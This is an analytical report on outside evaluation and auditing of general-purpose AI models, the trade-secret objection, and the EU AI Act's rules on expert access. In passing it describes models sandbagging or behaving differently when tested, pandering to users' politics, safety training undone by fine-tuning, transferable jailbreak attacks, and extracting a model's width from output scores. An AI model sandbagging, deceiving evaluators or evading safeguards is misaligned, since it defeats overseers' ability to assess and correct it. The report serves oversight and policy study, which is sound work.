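# Independent expert assessment of general-purpose AI models, and the objection that it exposes trade secrets

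## What outside experts would examine, and what developers want to keep secret

In an independent assessment of AI, people who do not work for the company that trained a model examine the model or the company. The debate is mostly about general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which can do many different tasks and which other firms build into their products. The companies that train these models, called developers, run most of the tests themselves and choose which results to publish. Since 2023, lawmakers, researchers and some developers have proposed that outsiders check this work, and a few laws now require it. Developers have often objected that any thorough check gives third parties their confidential information.

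Suppose a developer announces a new model and says that it is highly capable, that the company's researchers understand how it works, and that it is safe to release. A government asks an outside expert to check whether this is true. The expert would need different tests for each claim, and the developer would have to provide different things for each test.

### Performance, interpretability and safety

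Performance is a model's measured ability on defined tasks. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* is a guide to measuring it, written by government bodies from nine countries and the European Union. Evaluators, who test the model itself, first specify in writing the ability they want to measure. They then choose tasks that measure it and decide how to ask the questions and score the answers. It is easy to choose the wrong tasks. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, gives the example of a test of knowledge about pathogens, which might measure the ability to build a biological weapon or only general knowledge of microbiology.

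A model may fail a task under one wording and pass it under another, or pass once it has more time to reason. Evaluators therefore adjust the instructions and settings until the model does as well as it can, a process called elicitation. In doing so, they may fit the instructions too closely to the particular questions. As a rule of thumb, the network advises experimenting on two to five questions, tuning on 70 to 80 per cent of the set, and leaving the remaining 20 to 30 per cent unseen until the final run. Even then, a high score can mislead, because the model may have looked up the answers online or may behave differently when something in the question suggests a test.

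A model may also do well on a test because it has memorized the answers. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4, which could draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for making diagrams. This looked impressive to people who did not know how many TikZ drawings of animals were already on the web. Without access to the training data, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the drawing was new.

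Interpretability is how far people can explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. To assess it, experts have to examine the model's activations, the intermediate values it computes while processing an input, and test whether an explanation based on them predicts what the model will do. Asking the model is not enough, because the reasons language models give for their answers tend not to match what they computed.

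*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model suspected of telling conservatives and liberals different things to please them. Assessors who can only query the model can look for pandering in its answers, but if they find none, they may not have tried the right queries. If they also have access to the model's activations, they can train a small classifier to predict from them whether the user has revealed a conservative or a liberal view. If no classifier can do this, the model is probably not carrying the information forward, and so cannot act on it.

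A classifier's failure doesn't prove that the information is absent, since a better classifier might find it. Success proves only that the information is present. To learn whether the model uses it, assessors have to alter the activations and see whether the answers change as the explanation predicts. Casper and colleagues conceded in 2024 that these methods were imperfect and that thorough analysis of a large model remained an open challenge.

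Safety covers what harm a model could do, what it tends to do, and how well its safeguards hold. To measure dangerous capabilities, such as writing working attack code, evaluators want a version of the model without safeguards, because a refusal to answer can look much like an inability to answer. To measure harmful tendencies, or propensities, they look at how often the model does something harmful when it could, such as deceiving a user. Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it can, is hard to test for. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, cites a warning by the evaluation organisation METR that its set-up for testing OpenAI's o3 model was "not robust to sandbagging by the model" and that it had limited information about the model.

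Safeguards are measures that stop users from getting harmful help, such as training the model to refuse or filtering requests and answers. Testers attack them as a criminal would, by rewording a request or persisting over a long conversation. The Frontier Model Forum itself reports that training a model to refuse often makes only shallow changes and leaves the harmful ability accessible.

### Testing a model and auditing a company

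None of these tests establishes whether the developer keeps its promises. An auditor investigates that by checking the company's claims, controls or compliance against stated criteria. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes evaluation, which measures the properties of a system or an organisation, from verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true. An audit in the paper's sense needs both. An evaluator might report finding no sign, after three weeks of queries, that a model can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. An auditor might rerun the company's own tests, look for unfavourable results the company left out, and check whether managers followed its rule for approving a release. The auditor needs decision logs, incident reports, internal risk assessments and interviews with staff to do this.

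A model can pass a safety test even if its developer's practices are unsafe. Staff may be using a more powerful model internally that no evaluator has seen, or thieves may be able to steal the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. The developer may also test one version and sell another. Bucknall and colleagues see a commercial incentive for this, since the version that does best in a safety test may not be the one customers like best.

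An audit is less reliable the more the auditor takes the company's word, and Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four levels of assurance largely on that basis. Findings also go out of date. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that a finding should apply only to the version and use that the assessor examined, so an updated model needs a new review.

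### What makes an assessor independent

An assessor from outside the company may still depend on it. The assessor's independence depends on who selected them, who pays them, who set the scope, and who controls publication. According to Kalkar and colleagues, at present this is mostly the developer, because it holds the data, logs and models that the assessment requires.

Paying assessors the same fee whatever the result doesn't make them fully independent, because they still hope for the next contract. Financial auditors treat a client that supplies more than 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's annual fees as a possible threat to the firm's independence. Brundage and colleagues suspect that AI auditors would struggle to stay under such a limit because there are so few frontier developers to serve. Many of the qualified experts also own shares in one of these developers. If the scope of an assessment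 is narrow enough, a company can formally meet its commitment without anyone examining the serious risks.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) extends these questions to equipment, funding, and whether assessors can repeat and continue the work. Even a government can fall short on these points. In a joint exercise on testing AI agents, Kenya contributed new tasks about fraud and phishing, but it did not set the scoring, and the tests ran on the lead participant's platform. An unpublished finding may still lead a developer to fix a fault, but it gives nobody else a reason to trust the model.

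### Levels of access

How much assessors can find out depends on the access the developer gives them. With black-box access, they can only send inputs and read outputs. White-box access adds the weights, the activations and the gradients, which measure how a small change to an input or a weight would alter the output. Grey-box access lies in between. Casper and colleagues added the term "outside-the-box" for access to related material such as code, data and documents. They worked out what each level allows and what it puts at risk, and Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) later did the same in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. Fine-tuning, or further training on a small set of new examples, is a recurring technique.

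| What the assessor sees | What the assessor can find | What could leak |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box: the model's answers, sometimes with its written reasoning or with the filters off | Abilities on test tasks; harmful answers; some ways round the safeguards | Enough answers to train an imitation; passages of training data; working attacks on the safeguards |
| Grey-box: some internals as well, such as the probability of each possible next word | More exact scores from fewer runs; weaknesses that sampling of answers misses | The model's size and parts of its design |
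| White-box: weights, activations and gradients, with freedom to alter them | Failures that a search of inputs would probably miss; whether the model represents a given concept; abilities that safety training has hidden | The whole model, if someone copies the weights; parts of it, rebuilt from other internals |
| Outside-the-box: training data, source code, documents, logs, internal test results, staff | The origin of a flaw; test questions in the training data; gaps between claims and practice | Training methods; the make-up of the data; personal information; known holes in the safeguards |

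Ordinary query access already leaks information about a model. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) lists earlier work in which researchers used it to infer a model's characteristics, extract its training data and imitate it. Imitation, or distillation, means asking a model many questions and training a second model on the answers. Extraction works because models memorise some of the text they trained on and will repeat it when given the right prompt. Paying customers have this access too, so an assessor who queries a model already on sale adds little to the risk. The extra exposure begins when assessors can query unreleased models or versions that lack safeguards.

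Grey-box access can reveal more than a developer might expect, including the model's width, an architectural detail that developers now tend to withhold. At its last step, a typical language model multiplies an internal list of *d* numbers, where *d* is the width, by a fixed matrix to get a score for each of the many thousands of possible next words. No matter how many of these score lists someone collects, at most *d* of them can be linearly independent, meaning that none can be built by adding up multiples of the others. Someone who collects more than *d* full lists and counts the independent ones therefore learns *d*. Charnock and colleagues cite this kind of attack as a reason for caution.

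The labels are only a rough guide to danger, though. Casper and colleagues think that sharing a small subset of the weights would be fairly harmless, but that sharing certain products of weights and activations might allow an outsider to reconstruct part of the model. Researchers also apply the labels differently. Charnock and colleagues count basic fine-tuning as grey-box access, whereas Casper and colleagues group it with white-box techniques.

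### The argument over black-box audits

In early 2024, as far as the public knew, outsiders who tested the leading closed models had only black-box access and a little documentation. Casper and colleagues argued that this is too little for a rigorous audit, and the debate about access has largely followed their framing since. A language model has far too many possible inputs to try them all, so assessors who can only query it must guess which ones matter. They can prove that a failure exists by finding one, but without further assumptions they cannot prove that none exists. Gradients guide the search by indicating which change to an input would push the model towards a harmful answer. Researchers used open models to compute several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, and found that the attacks also worked on these closed models.

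The paper's strongest evidence is probably that fine-tuning a language model on a small number of harmful examples can undo almost all of its safety training. Anyone who steals the model, or any customer the developer allows to fine-tune it, can then use the ability that its refusals concealed, and a black-box test may never reveal that ability. A developer that knows the test questions can also manipulate black-box results by adjusting the model to pass without fixing the underlying flaw.

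Three of the paper's authors worked at Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates models, so they had some interest in wider access. Google had an interest on the other side. In 2021, while lobbying the European Union over its AI Act, it maintained that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, such as input/output auditing. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated.

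*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) takes a more modest position, treating black-box access as the necessary minimum and leaving open when an auditor needs more. Queries show how the system behaves in practice, work on a model of any design, and carry less risk than deeper access. The two positions are closer than they sound, because Casper and colleagues also see some value in queries and tie deeper access to how much scrutiny people want. The remaining question of how much each further level of access adds is mostly empirical, and Goyal and colleagues found that the answer varies with the task.

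### The confidentiality objection

A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A developer can normally show a secret to an assessor who has signed a confidentiality agreement and still meet the "reasonable steps" requirement, but it cannot publish the secret and do so. Four bills on AI transparency therefore let developers redact trade secrets from the safety plans they must publish, according to an analysis in Lawfare, a legal publication. The commercial value must also come from secrecy, so a bad test result is not a trade secret merely because it would embarrass the company.

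Bucknall and colleagues put the conflict in set notation. Let *P* be the information that a developer wants to keep private and *R* the information that an evaluator requires. There is a privacy problem whenever *P* ∩ *R*, the overlap between the two, is not empty. On their inventory the overlap is large:

- The weights of the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to produce, on estimates from 2024.
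- Better architectures contribute to algorithmic progress that, by one estimate, has halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. OpenAI left the architecture out of its GPT-4 report and cited competition.
- Training methods can be worth as much. FlashAttention, a faster way to compute one common operation, brought a claimed 7.6-fold speed-up.
- Training data is expensive to assemble, above all when it consists of human judgements.

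Some of developers' reasons for secrecy have little to do with ordinary competition. For instance, a developer may want to hide its data to protect itself against copyright claims. Evaluators also have reason to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that sees the questions can train a model on them.

Business groups have mostly stated the objection in general terms. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2025) led a coalition against a bill on automated decision systems, not general-purpose models. It complained in a letter that outside auditors would have access to "highly sensitive and proprietary information" with no standards of care or liability. The Frontier Model Forum accepts outside assessment in suitable cases, but says that assessors should receive only the minimum information necessary and that developers should protect weights and training data. These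 general statements combine four claims, any one of which could be true while the others are false.

*Someone may copy the weights or the code.* This would be the most serious loss, since whoever copies the weights has the model and can strip out its safeguards. This claim also depends the most on practical arrangements. Casper and colleagues describe interfaces through which assessors could run white-box analyses on the developer's own servers without being able to download the weights, though when they wrote, nobody had yet designed one that was both secure and flexible enough for a rigorous audit. Without such an interface, assessors could work in a secure room on the developer's premises, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency's 300 or so inspectors go to nuclear sites.

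*Assessors' staff may carry methods to rivals.* People who examine several companies learn what works, and Charnock and colleagues warn that they could pass on this tacit knowledge without meaning to. A confidentiality agreement cannot fully prevent this, because they will still remember what they learned. Casper and colleagues answer that developers' own employees may be the greater risk, because developers regularly try to recruit one another's researchers. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge the concern but also see a benefit, because auditors who see several companies can spread good safety practice. However, safety methods are hard to separate from commercial ones. Bucknall and colleagues observe that stronger safeguards can make a model easier to deploy, so a developer may have reason to hide even a safety technique from competitors.

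*Published findings may reveal methods.* Explaining why a safeguard failed requires describing something of how it works. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators can publish, out of concern for trade secrets. Letting developers redact reports would protect those secrets, but it would also let them remove evidence of failures. Governments have not agreed on a solution. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* records agreement that evaluators should explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, but lists what they should share as an open question.

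*Disclosure may help people misuse the model, or expose users' data.* This would harm the public more than the developer's profits, so the objection would stand even if the company had no competitors. A transcript of a safety test may contain hazardous details about a pathogen or a working method for getting past the filters. Training data may include what people wrote or uploaded on the company's other services, and European data-protection law may prevent the company from sharing it even with a trusted assessor. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving the most hazardous reports only to evaluators with strong security, and letting others examine safeguards under supervision, for a limited time and with a log of everything they open. Withholding the material would be safer, but then nobody outside the company could judge how well the safeguards work.

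## The European Parliament's 2023 clause on independent experts, and what became law

On 14 June 2023, the European Parliament voted for a version of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, that named evaluation with independent experts as one way to assess general-purpose models. Negotiators later dropped that clause. The Act adopted in 2024 instead lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, inspect a model itself or appoint experts to do so. Companies objected to both arrangements. In 2023 they argued mainly about cost, scope and innovation. Secrecy became a leading complaint in 2026, when the Commission specified what access it might demand.

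### The wording of Article 28b

When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, most AI models did one narrow task, such as sorting images. Its draft therefore regulated finished AI systems according to their use, and asked suppliers of pre-trained models only to cooperate with the firms that built on them. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (Kutterer, 2024) traces how this changed. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, settled its position in December 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Under the Council's version, a developer could avoid regulation by forbidding high-risk uses in its terms. The Parliament moved more slowly, so it had time to write rules for the models themselves. Members passed them by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the Parliament's official summary of the vote.

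Article 28b of that text set out the duties of anyone who developed a "foundation model", then the usual term for a general-purpose model. Under point 2(c), the developer had to build the model so that, for as long as it was in use, it reached "appropriate levels" of six qualities: performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility, safety and cybersecurity. Corrigibility is how readily people can correct a model or stop it. Because interpretability was required, a developer whose model nobody could explain might have broken the law even if the model did no harm.

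However, the drafters gave no measure of what was "appropriate" for any of the six properties, and no accepted scale existed for interpretability. They applied the duty to the model's whole life, but the only testing they mentioned was before release.

The developer also had to have these levels checked by suitable methods, "such as model evaluation with the involvement of independent experts". The clause's other examples were a documented analysis and thorough testing before release. The words "such as" make outside experts an example, not a requirement. The law firm Sidley wrote in *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI* (2023) that developers "may seek to rely on independent experts". Microsoft read the clause as requiring them. In *EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), a paper for the negotiators, it warned against "a strict and blanket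 requirement" to involve such experts in developing every foundation model.

Sidley's reading fits the grammar better, but Microsoft's worry had some basis. The European Parliament's text would also have required developers to take account of the state of the art, including the latest assessment methods, and to keep their technical documentation available to national authorities for ten years. If outside evaluation had become normal practice, a developer that relied only on its own methods might have had to explain why they were good enough.

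Even a compulsory version would have guaranteed little, because the clause did not specify who would choose the experts, what they could see or who would read their findings. The duty fell on the developer, so the developer would presumably have picked and paid them. A consultant who sent the model some queries and reported privately to the company might have met the requirement.

### The objections of 2023

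The Parliament, the Council and the Commission then had to agree on a single text. In September 2023, Microsoft asked them to delete the independent experts from Article 28b. It argued that the requirement was disproportionate for models of every kind, that the young market for AI audits had too few qualified people, and that nobody knew who would count as an independent expert. It did not mention trade secrets at this point, and it said it had committed to arranging for independent auditors to access its own new and highly capable models.

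Microsoft did raise trade secrets elsewhere in the same paper. The Parliament wanted developers to write extensive technical documentation for the companies that build on their models, and Microsoft proposed that this should not require developers to compromise their trade secrets or intellectual property. Microsoft could naturally have added there that auditors endangered secrets too, so the omission suggests that its larger worries about experts were cost and feasibility.

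Microsoft also wanted predictability and interpretability removed, arguing that application developers' decisions heavily influence both. This is a fair point about predictability, since the same model can behave very differently when given different instructions or tools. The argument is weaker for interpretability, because a firm that rents a model through an online interface cannot see the model's internal workings and can do little to make them easier to explain.

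Google (2023) addressed a different part of the negotiations in an informal paper that October. By then the talks were moving towards tiers, with stricter rules for the most capable models. Google wrote that any extra tier should depend on a model's capabilities, measured by evaluating its outputs, and not on computing power, number of users or training data. Its argument was about scope, and it said this approach would keep the law up to date and in line with international practice. But the proposal would have suited a company that wanted to keep its methods private, because outsiders can evaluate outputs with black-box access. Google had made a similar case for input/output auditing in 2021.

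Spain, which held the Council's rotating presidency and negotiated for the governments, proposed a tiered system in October 2023. It included adversarial testing, in which outsiders would attack the most capable models to find their faults. The testing would have covered fewer developers than Article 28b but given outsiders a firmer role.

Some European developers opposed rules of this kind altogether. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, both young companies building their own models, argued that the law should regulate uses of AI, not the underlying models. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy made a similar argument in a joint paper. They preferred self-regulation through codes of conduct, with no sanctions at first, and wanted developers to publish basic descriptions of their models. Their stated concern was that binding rules would hold back European innovation, not that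 inspectors would learn secrets.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, argued the opposite in December 2023 by comparing AI with medicines. Drawing on the practice of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), it said regulators should examine the safety evidence directly, with support from independent third parties, because companies' own assessments tend to be of lower quality. The comparison is also useful on trade secrets, because drug makers already give the FDA confidential details of their manufacturing without making them public. It is less useful for deciding how to test models, because drug regulators can rely on established trial designs and nothing comparable existed for general-purpose models.

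### What Article 55 kept and dropped

The negotiators reached a political agreement on 8 December 2023. According to Kutterer, they took much of the substance from the Parliament, the structure from the Council and some elements from the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. All developers of general-purpose models must document how they trained and tested a model, including the results of its evaluation. Developers whose models pose a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most capable models, have further duties. Contrary to Google's position on computing power, the law presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

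Article 55 further requires the developer to evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including documented adversarial testing. The developer must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. The article does not mention outside experts, but recital 114, part of the explanatory preamble, says that developers should test "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing".

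Outside testing was therefore optional in both 2023 and 2024, but it moved from a binding article to a recital, which helps courts interpret the law without imposing a duty of its own. An annex requires developers of models with systemic risk to describe any internal or external adversarial testing in their documentation, so the Commission can at least find out whether outsiders took part. A voluntary code of practice later gave more detail on when developers should bring in external evaluators.

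Article 55 covers three of the six qualities in the Parliament's clause. It makes cybersecurity a separate duty, and it covers performance and safety indirectly, through the duties to evaluate the model and reduce its risks. It does not mention predictability, interpretability or corrigibility.

This changed the kind of duty as well as the wording. The Parliament wanted developers to build models with certain qualities, whereas Article 55 requires them to test their models and reduce the risks. A developer can now comply even if nobody understands its model, provided it tests the model properly and deals with the risks it finds. That is a loss for anyone who thinks outward behaviour is a poor guide to safety. There was a practical reason for the change, though, because a regulator could hardly have fined a company for too little interpretability when nobody could say how much was enough.

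Microsoft had asked for two of the three missing words to be removed. Its request may have had little to do with the result, though, because the negotiators replaced the whole of Article 28b with a different structure.

Secrecy is also a poor explanation for the lack of a compulsory outside assessment. The Digital Services Act already required very large platforms to pay for an independent audit at least once a year, and let them leave confidential information out of the published report. The negotiators took the idea of systemic risk from that law but not the audit requirement. Admittedly, a platform's auditor does not normally need access to anything as easy to steal, or as damaging to lose, as a model's weights.

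### How the Commission can inspect a model

The Act gives the Commission a stronger power than anything in Article 28b. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a general-purpose model whether or not the developer has invited anyone in. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lays down the procedure, and it has been in force since 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), a reference copy of the text. An inspection would go roughly as follows:

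1. The Commission normally starts by requesting documents and information. If it wants to check whether a developer complies with the Act, it may evaluate the model only when this information is insufficient. It may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, in particular after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise it.
2. The AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, consults a board of member states' representatives. It may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards.
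3. The Commission decides whether its own staff or outside experts will carry out the evaluation.
4. The Commission adopts a decision requesting access. It must give the legal basis, purpose and reasons, set a deadline, and specify the technical means, tools, components and conditions of access.
5. The developer provides the access without undue delay. If it refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

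To find experts, the Commission can publish a call for expressions of interest and keep a standing list of suitable people, appoint members of the scientific panel directly, or use the EU's ordinary procurement rules. Experts must have relevant technical competence and be independent of any developer. To judge their independence, the Commission considers shared ownership, management, staff and resources, earlier appointments, and contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. Each expert must also declare their interests.

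This settles one problem that Article 28b left open, since a public authority now selects the evaluators and sets their task. But it does not make them fully independent, because the Commission has to "take into account" an expert's ties to developers, but no particular tie automatically disqualifies them.

The Commission can ask for anything from black-box to full white-box access to a model. Article 92 mentions application programming interfaces, which let software send queries to a model, and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The regulation adds the model's weights, internal access, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and modify the system's state during an interaction. The developer has no duty to make its model interpretable, but with this access the Commission's experts may be able to study the internal workings themselves.

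It is unclear whether the Commission has used this power. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026) gave August 2026 as the planned start of enforcement for new models, and August 2027 for models that were on the market before August 2025. So by early December 2026, the full procedure had been available to the Commission for less than four months. Neither the Act nor the regulation requires the Commission to announce an evaluation, so one could be under way without the public knowing.

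### What changed between the draft and the final text

The Commission published a draft of the regulation on 12 March 2026 and took comments until 9 April. Two trade associations wanted narrower access and stronger protection of confidential information: CCIA Europe (2026), which represents computer, communications and internet companies, and BSA (2026), which represents business software firms, including Microsoft and OpenAI. In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, Uuk (2026) welcomed the broad access on behalf of the Future of Life Institute and asked for stricter rules on the experts.

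| Matter | Draft, March 2026 | Main requests | Final text, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth of access | Source code, weights, hosting infrastructure, system state, and whatever access employees have | BSA: remove source code, weights and employee-level access | All remain, and employee-level access is no longer the upper limit; access must suit the aims of the evaluation |
| Logs of the Commission's access | The developer may have to "disable and remove" them | BSA and CCIA Europe: delete this power; Uuk: keep it | The developer may have to disable them |
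| Developer's say over experts | No formal way to object | CCIA Europe: a right to object on objective grounds | The developer may submit reasoned observations |
| Experts' ties to developers | Contracts with the developer over the previous 12 months count | Uuk: compulsory declarations, a wider range of ties, and a 12-month bar on joining a developer afterwards | Declarations are compulsory and contracts with any developer count; no bar on later jobs |
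| Data shared in real time | The Commission sets the method | CCIA Europe: consult the developer | The Commission may invite the developer to propose other methods |
| Time to answer preliminary findings | At least 14 days | CCIA Europe: at least four weeks | At least 21 days |

Industry gained several procedural concessions but lost on the depth of access. One association, AI & Partners, had objected in feedback quoted by PPC Land that employee-level access was an inconsistent standard because it would vary between companies. It suggested access "necessary and proportionate to the evaluation objectives". The Commission chose the looser phrase "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". It also stated that employee-level access was not the limit, so a company can't narrow the inspection by restricting what its own staff can see.

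BSA makes a serious case against handing over weights. It cites a 2024 study by RAND, a research organisation, that lists 38 ways attackers might steal them. Regulators also expect developers to guard their weights closely, so demanding access to them is awkward. And if the EU can compel this access, governments with weaker security or hostile aims may demand it too.

BSA goes too far, however, when it concludes that the AI Office can do everything it needs without access to weights, since queries alone may miss abilities that fine-tuning would bring out. BSA's own list of alternatives includes secure execution environments in which the developer keeps custody of the model. There, an expert could analyse or fine-tune the weights without taking a copy. Since this would still be access to weights, it supports regulating how experts get that access rather than removing it from the text. The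 final regulation allows this arrangement, because each decision must specify the technical means and conditions, but does not guarantee it, and the Commission could in principle ask for a copy.

BSA also wanted to let evaluators inspect the system's state but not modify it, for fear that they would alter a live model. Customers would have reason to complain if an evaluator changed the model they were using, but evaluators can work on a separate copy inside the developer's systems. They have to alter a model's activations to test an explanation of its behaviour, and a ban on modification would have ruled out that test.

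The dispute over logs is harder to settle, because the evaluators want to keep their tests confidential and the developer wants to do the same with its model. Uuk supports switching the logs off, because a developer that watched the Commission's tests could adapt the model's behaviour to them. BSA replies that the developer could not then check whether the Commission had used its access only for the stated purpose. CCIA Europe adds that logs are part of the cybersecurity that Article 55 requires.

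The confidentiality objection is probably strongest here. If someone leaked the weights after the developer had switched off its logs, the leak would be difficult to trace. The regulation limits the power to what is necessary for the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation, but does not require anyone else to keep a record. BSA proposed a logging protocol agreed by both sides, and CCIA Europe suggested a controlled environment for the evaluation. A log that a third party held and opened only after a suspected breach would seem to meet both concerns.

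Industry groups also question whether the Commission has exceeded its legal powers. An implementing regulation can fill in the details of the Act, but it cannot give the Commission new powers. BSA says that Article 92 provides no basis for disabling logs, and CCIA Europe thinks that unlimited access to a model goes beyond the article. The industry's case is weak on source code, because the Act expressly names it. The Act does not name weights, but the phrase "further appropriate technical means and tools" is broad, and BSA itself calls the article "deliberately open-ended". The power over logs looks more open to challenge, since the Act gives access to the model but does not mention the developer's own security records.

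### How the law protects what the inspectors learn

Article 78 requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the Act to keep what they learn confidential. It protects trade secrets, other confidential business information and intellectual property, expressly including source code. Authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary for their task, and they must store it securely and delete it once they no longer need it. Narrow exceptions, taken from EU trade secrets law, cover cases such as a person revealing wrongdoing in the public interest.

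CCIA Europe complained that the draft disregarded these security duties and did not require experts to delete what they had received. The European Commission addressed most of this complaint in the final text by applying the same paragraph of Article 78 to the experts. The Commission must also assess an expert's security arrangements before appointing them, and can end the appointment if the expert fails to protect confidential information. The EU treaties' rule on professional secrecy also binds experts, even after their work ends.

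An inspection that leads to proceedings for a fine creates a further risk, because the accused developer has a right to see the evidence, and the Commission's file may hold secrets that belong to other companies, including rivals. Under the regulation, the developer itself receives the documents mentioned in the preliminary findings with the secrets blacked out. Only a limited number of named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may read the full file, and they may not pass on what they read. In exceptional cases the Commission can withhold a document even from them.

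The Commission can require companies to mark confidential passages, justify each confidentiality claim and supply a redacted version. If they fail to do so, it may treat the information as not confidential. The Commission may also decide to disclose a business secret because of an overriding interest, and the company then has one week to object. If the company objects, the Commission can still order disclosure by a reasoned decision, which cannot take effect for at least another week. CCIA Europe called the one-week limit too short for a large or complex set of documents, but the Commission kept it.

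### Telling an authority and telling the public

Defenders of independent assessment often answer the confidentiality objection by saying that showing a secret to an authority is different from publishing it, and legally they are right. Under the EU's Trade Secrets Directive, information remains secret as long as it is not generally known or readily accessible to people who normally deal with that kind of information. An inspector bound to secrecy can read a training method without making it generally known. The directive also leaves in place other laws that require companies to disclose information to public authorities, so a developer cannot refuse an inspection merely by calling something a trade secret.

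The AI Act's ordinary rules rely on this difference. Developers must publish a summary of the content they used for training, but they give the more detailed technical documentation to the authorities on request. According to Kutterer, who worked from a leaked compromise text, this documentation includes the model's architecture, design specifications and the computing resources used in training. A regulator can therefore receive the kind of detail that OpenAI left out of its public GPT-4 report without OpenAI's rivals seeing it.

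BSA nevertheless asked the Commission to remove access to source code because such access "could lead to the divulgation of proprietary information to competitors". It did not explain how the code would get from an inspector to a competitor. That could happen mainly through theft or through the experts themselves.

Theft is the harder risk to dismiss, because a legal duty of confidentiality doesn't stop an attacker. If someone stole the weights from the Commission or one of its experts, the developer might win compensation, but the loss of secrecy could not be reversed. The risk depends much more on where the weights are stored than on who has agreed to keep them secret. Experts working on the developer's own servers would add little risk, but each extra copy of the weights would give attackers another target.

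The experts could also carry methods from one company to another. CCIA Europe objected that the same person might evaluate several competing developers and accidentally leak trade secrets. The final regulation makes earlier evaluations for the Commission a factor in judging an expert's independence, but it does not prevent repeat appointments. A ban would further limit the small pool of qualified people and make it harder for them to learn by comparing models.

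Under the regulation, outside lawyers and experts who read the full file for an accused developer must tell the Commission if they join that company, or another in the same market, within three years of the investigation. Oddly, the experts who examined the model itself have no such duty. They must keep its secrets, but the regulation doesn't stop them from taking a job with a rival the following month. Uuk's proposed 12-month bar would have reduced this risk, although his concern was that experts might go easy on a developer they hoped to work for.

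Confidential inspection also leaves the public dependent on the Commission's judgement. The Commission can order changes or impose a fine based on what it has seen, but customers and independent researchers cannot check its reasoning if it publishes nothing. Uuk asked the Commission to publish summary findings after each evaluation, with legitimate trade secrets removed. The final regulation does not require this, though Article 78 probably does not prevent the Commission from choosing to publish such a summary, as long as it reveals no protected information.

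## The EU code of practice and its external evaluators

The AI Act lets developers choose between internal and outside testing, but the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI narrows that choice. Developers can voluntarily follow the code to show that they comply with the Act. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to have independent external evaluators test a model before release, unless one of two exemptions applies. The Commission presented the final version on 10 July 2025. That day, Bitkom (2025), a German digital industry association, said the code was simpler than its early drafts but its testing duties were broad and vaguely worded.

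Independent experts appointed by the Commission led the drafting of the code over nine months. They wrote in a statement, included in the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, that they assumed the chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. They gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the models they had in mind.

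By 30 July 2025, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Anthropic had committed to signing the code and Meta had refused, according to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*, a web page about the drafting. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta must still meet the Act's requirements and show its compliance in another way, but it has not committed under the code to using external evaluators.

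### What Appendix 3.5 requires

Before placing a model on the market, a signatory must assess at least four systemic risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. Appendix 3.5 applies to each risk separately. Unless an exemption applies, the developer has to do the following:

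1. Look for external evaluators early, for example through a public call that stays open for 20 business days.
2. Check that they have expertise in the risk, experience of testing models and suitable security arrangements. If they need to see commercially confidential information, they must also have agreed to protect it.
3. Give them adequate access to the model. Where appropriate, this includes its activations, gradients, raw output scores and written reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards.
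4. Give them the information they need, such as the model's standing instructions, relevant training data, test sets and earlier test results.
5. Allow enough time, computing power and engineering support. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most risks and methods.
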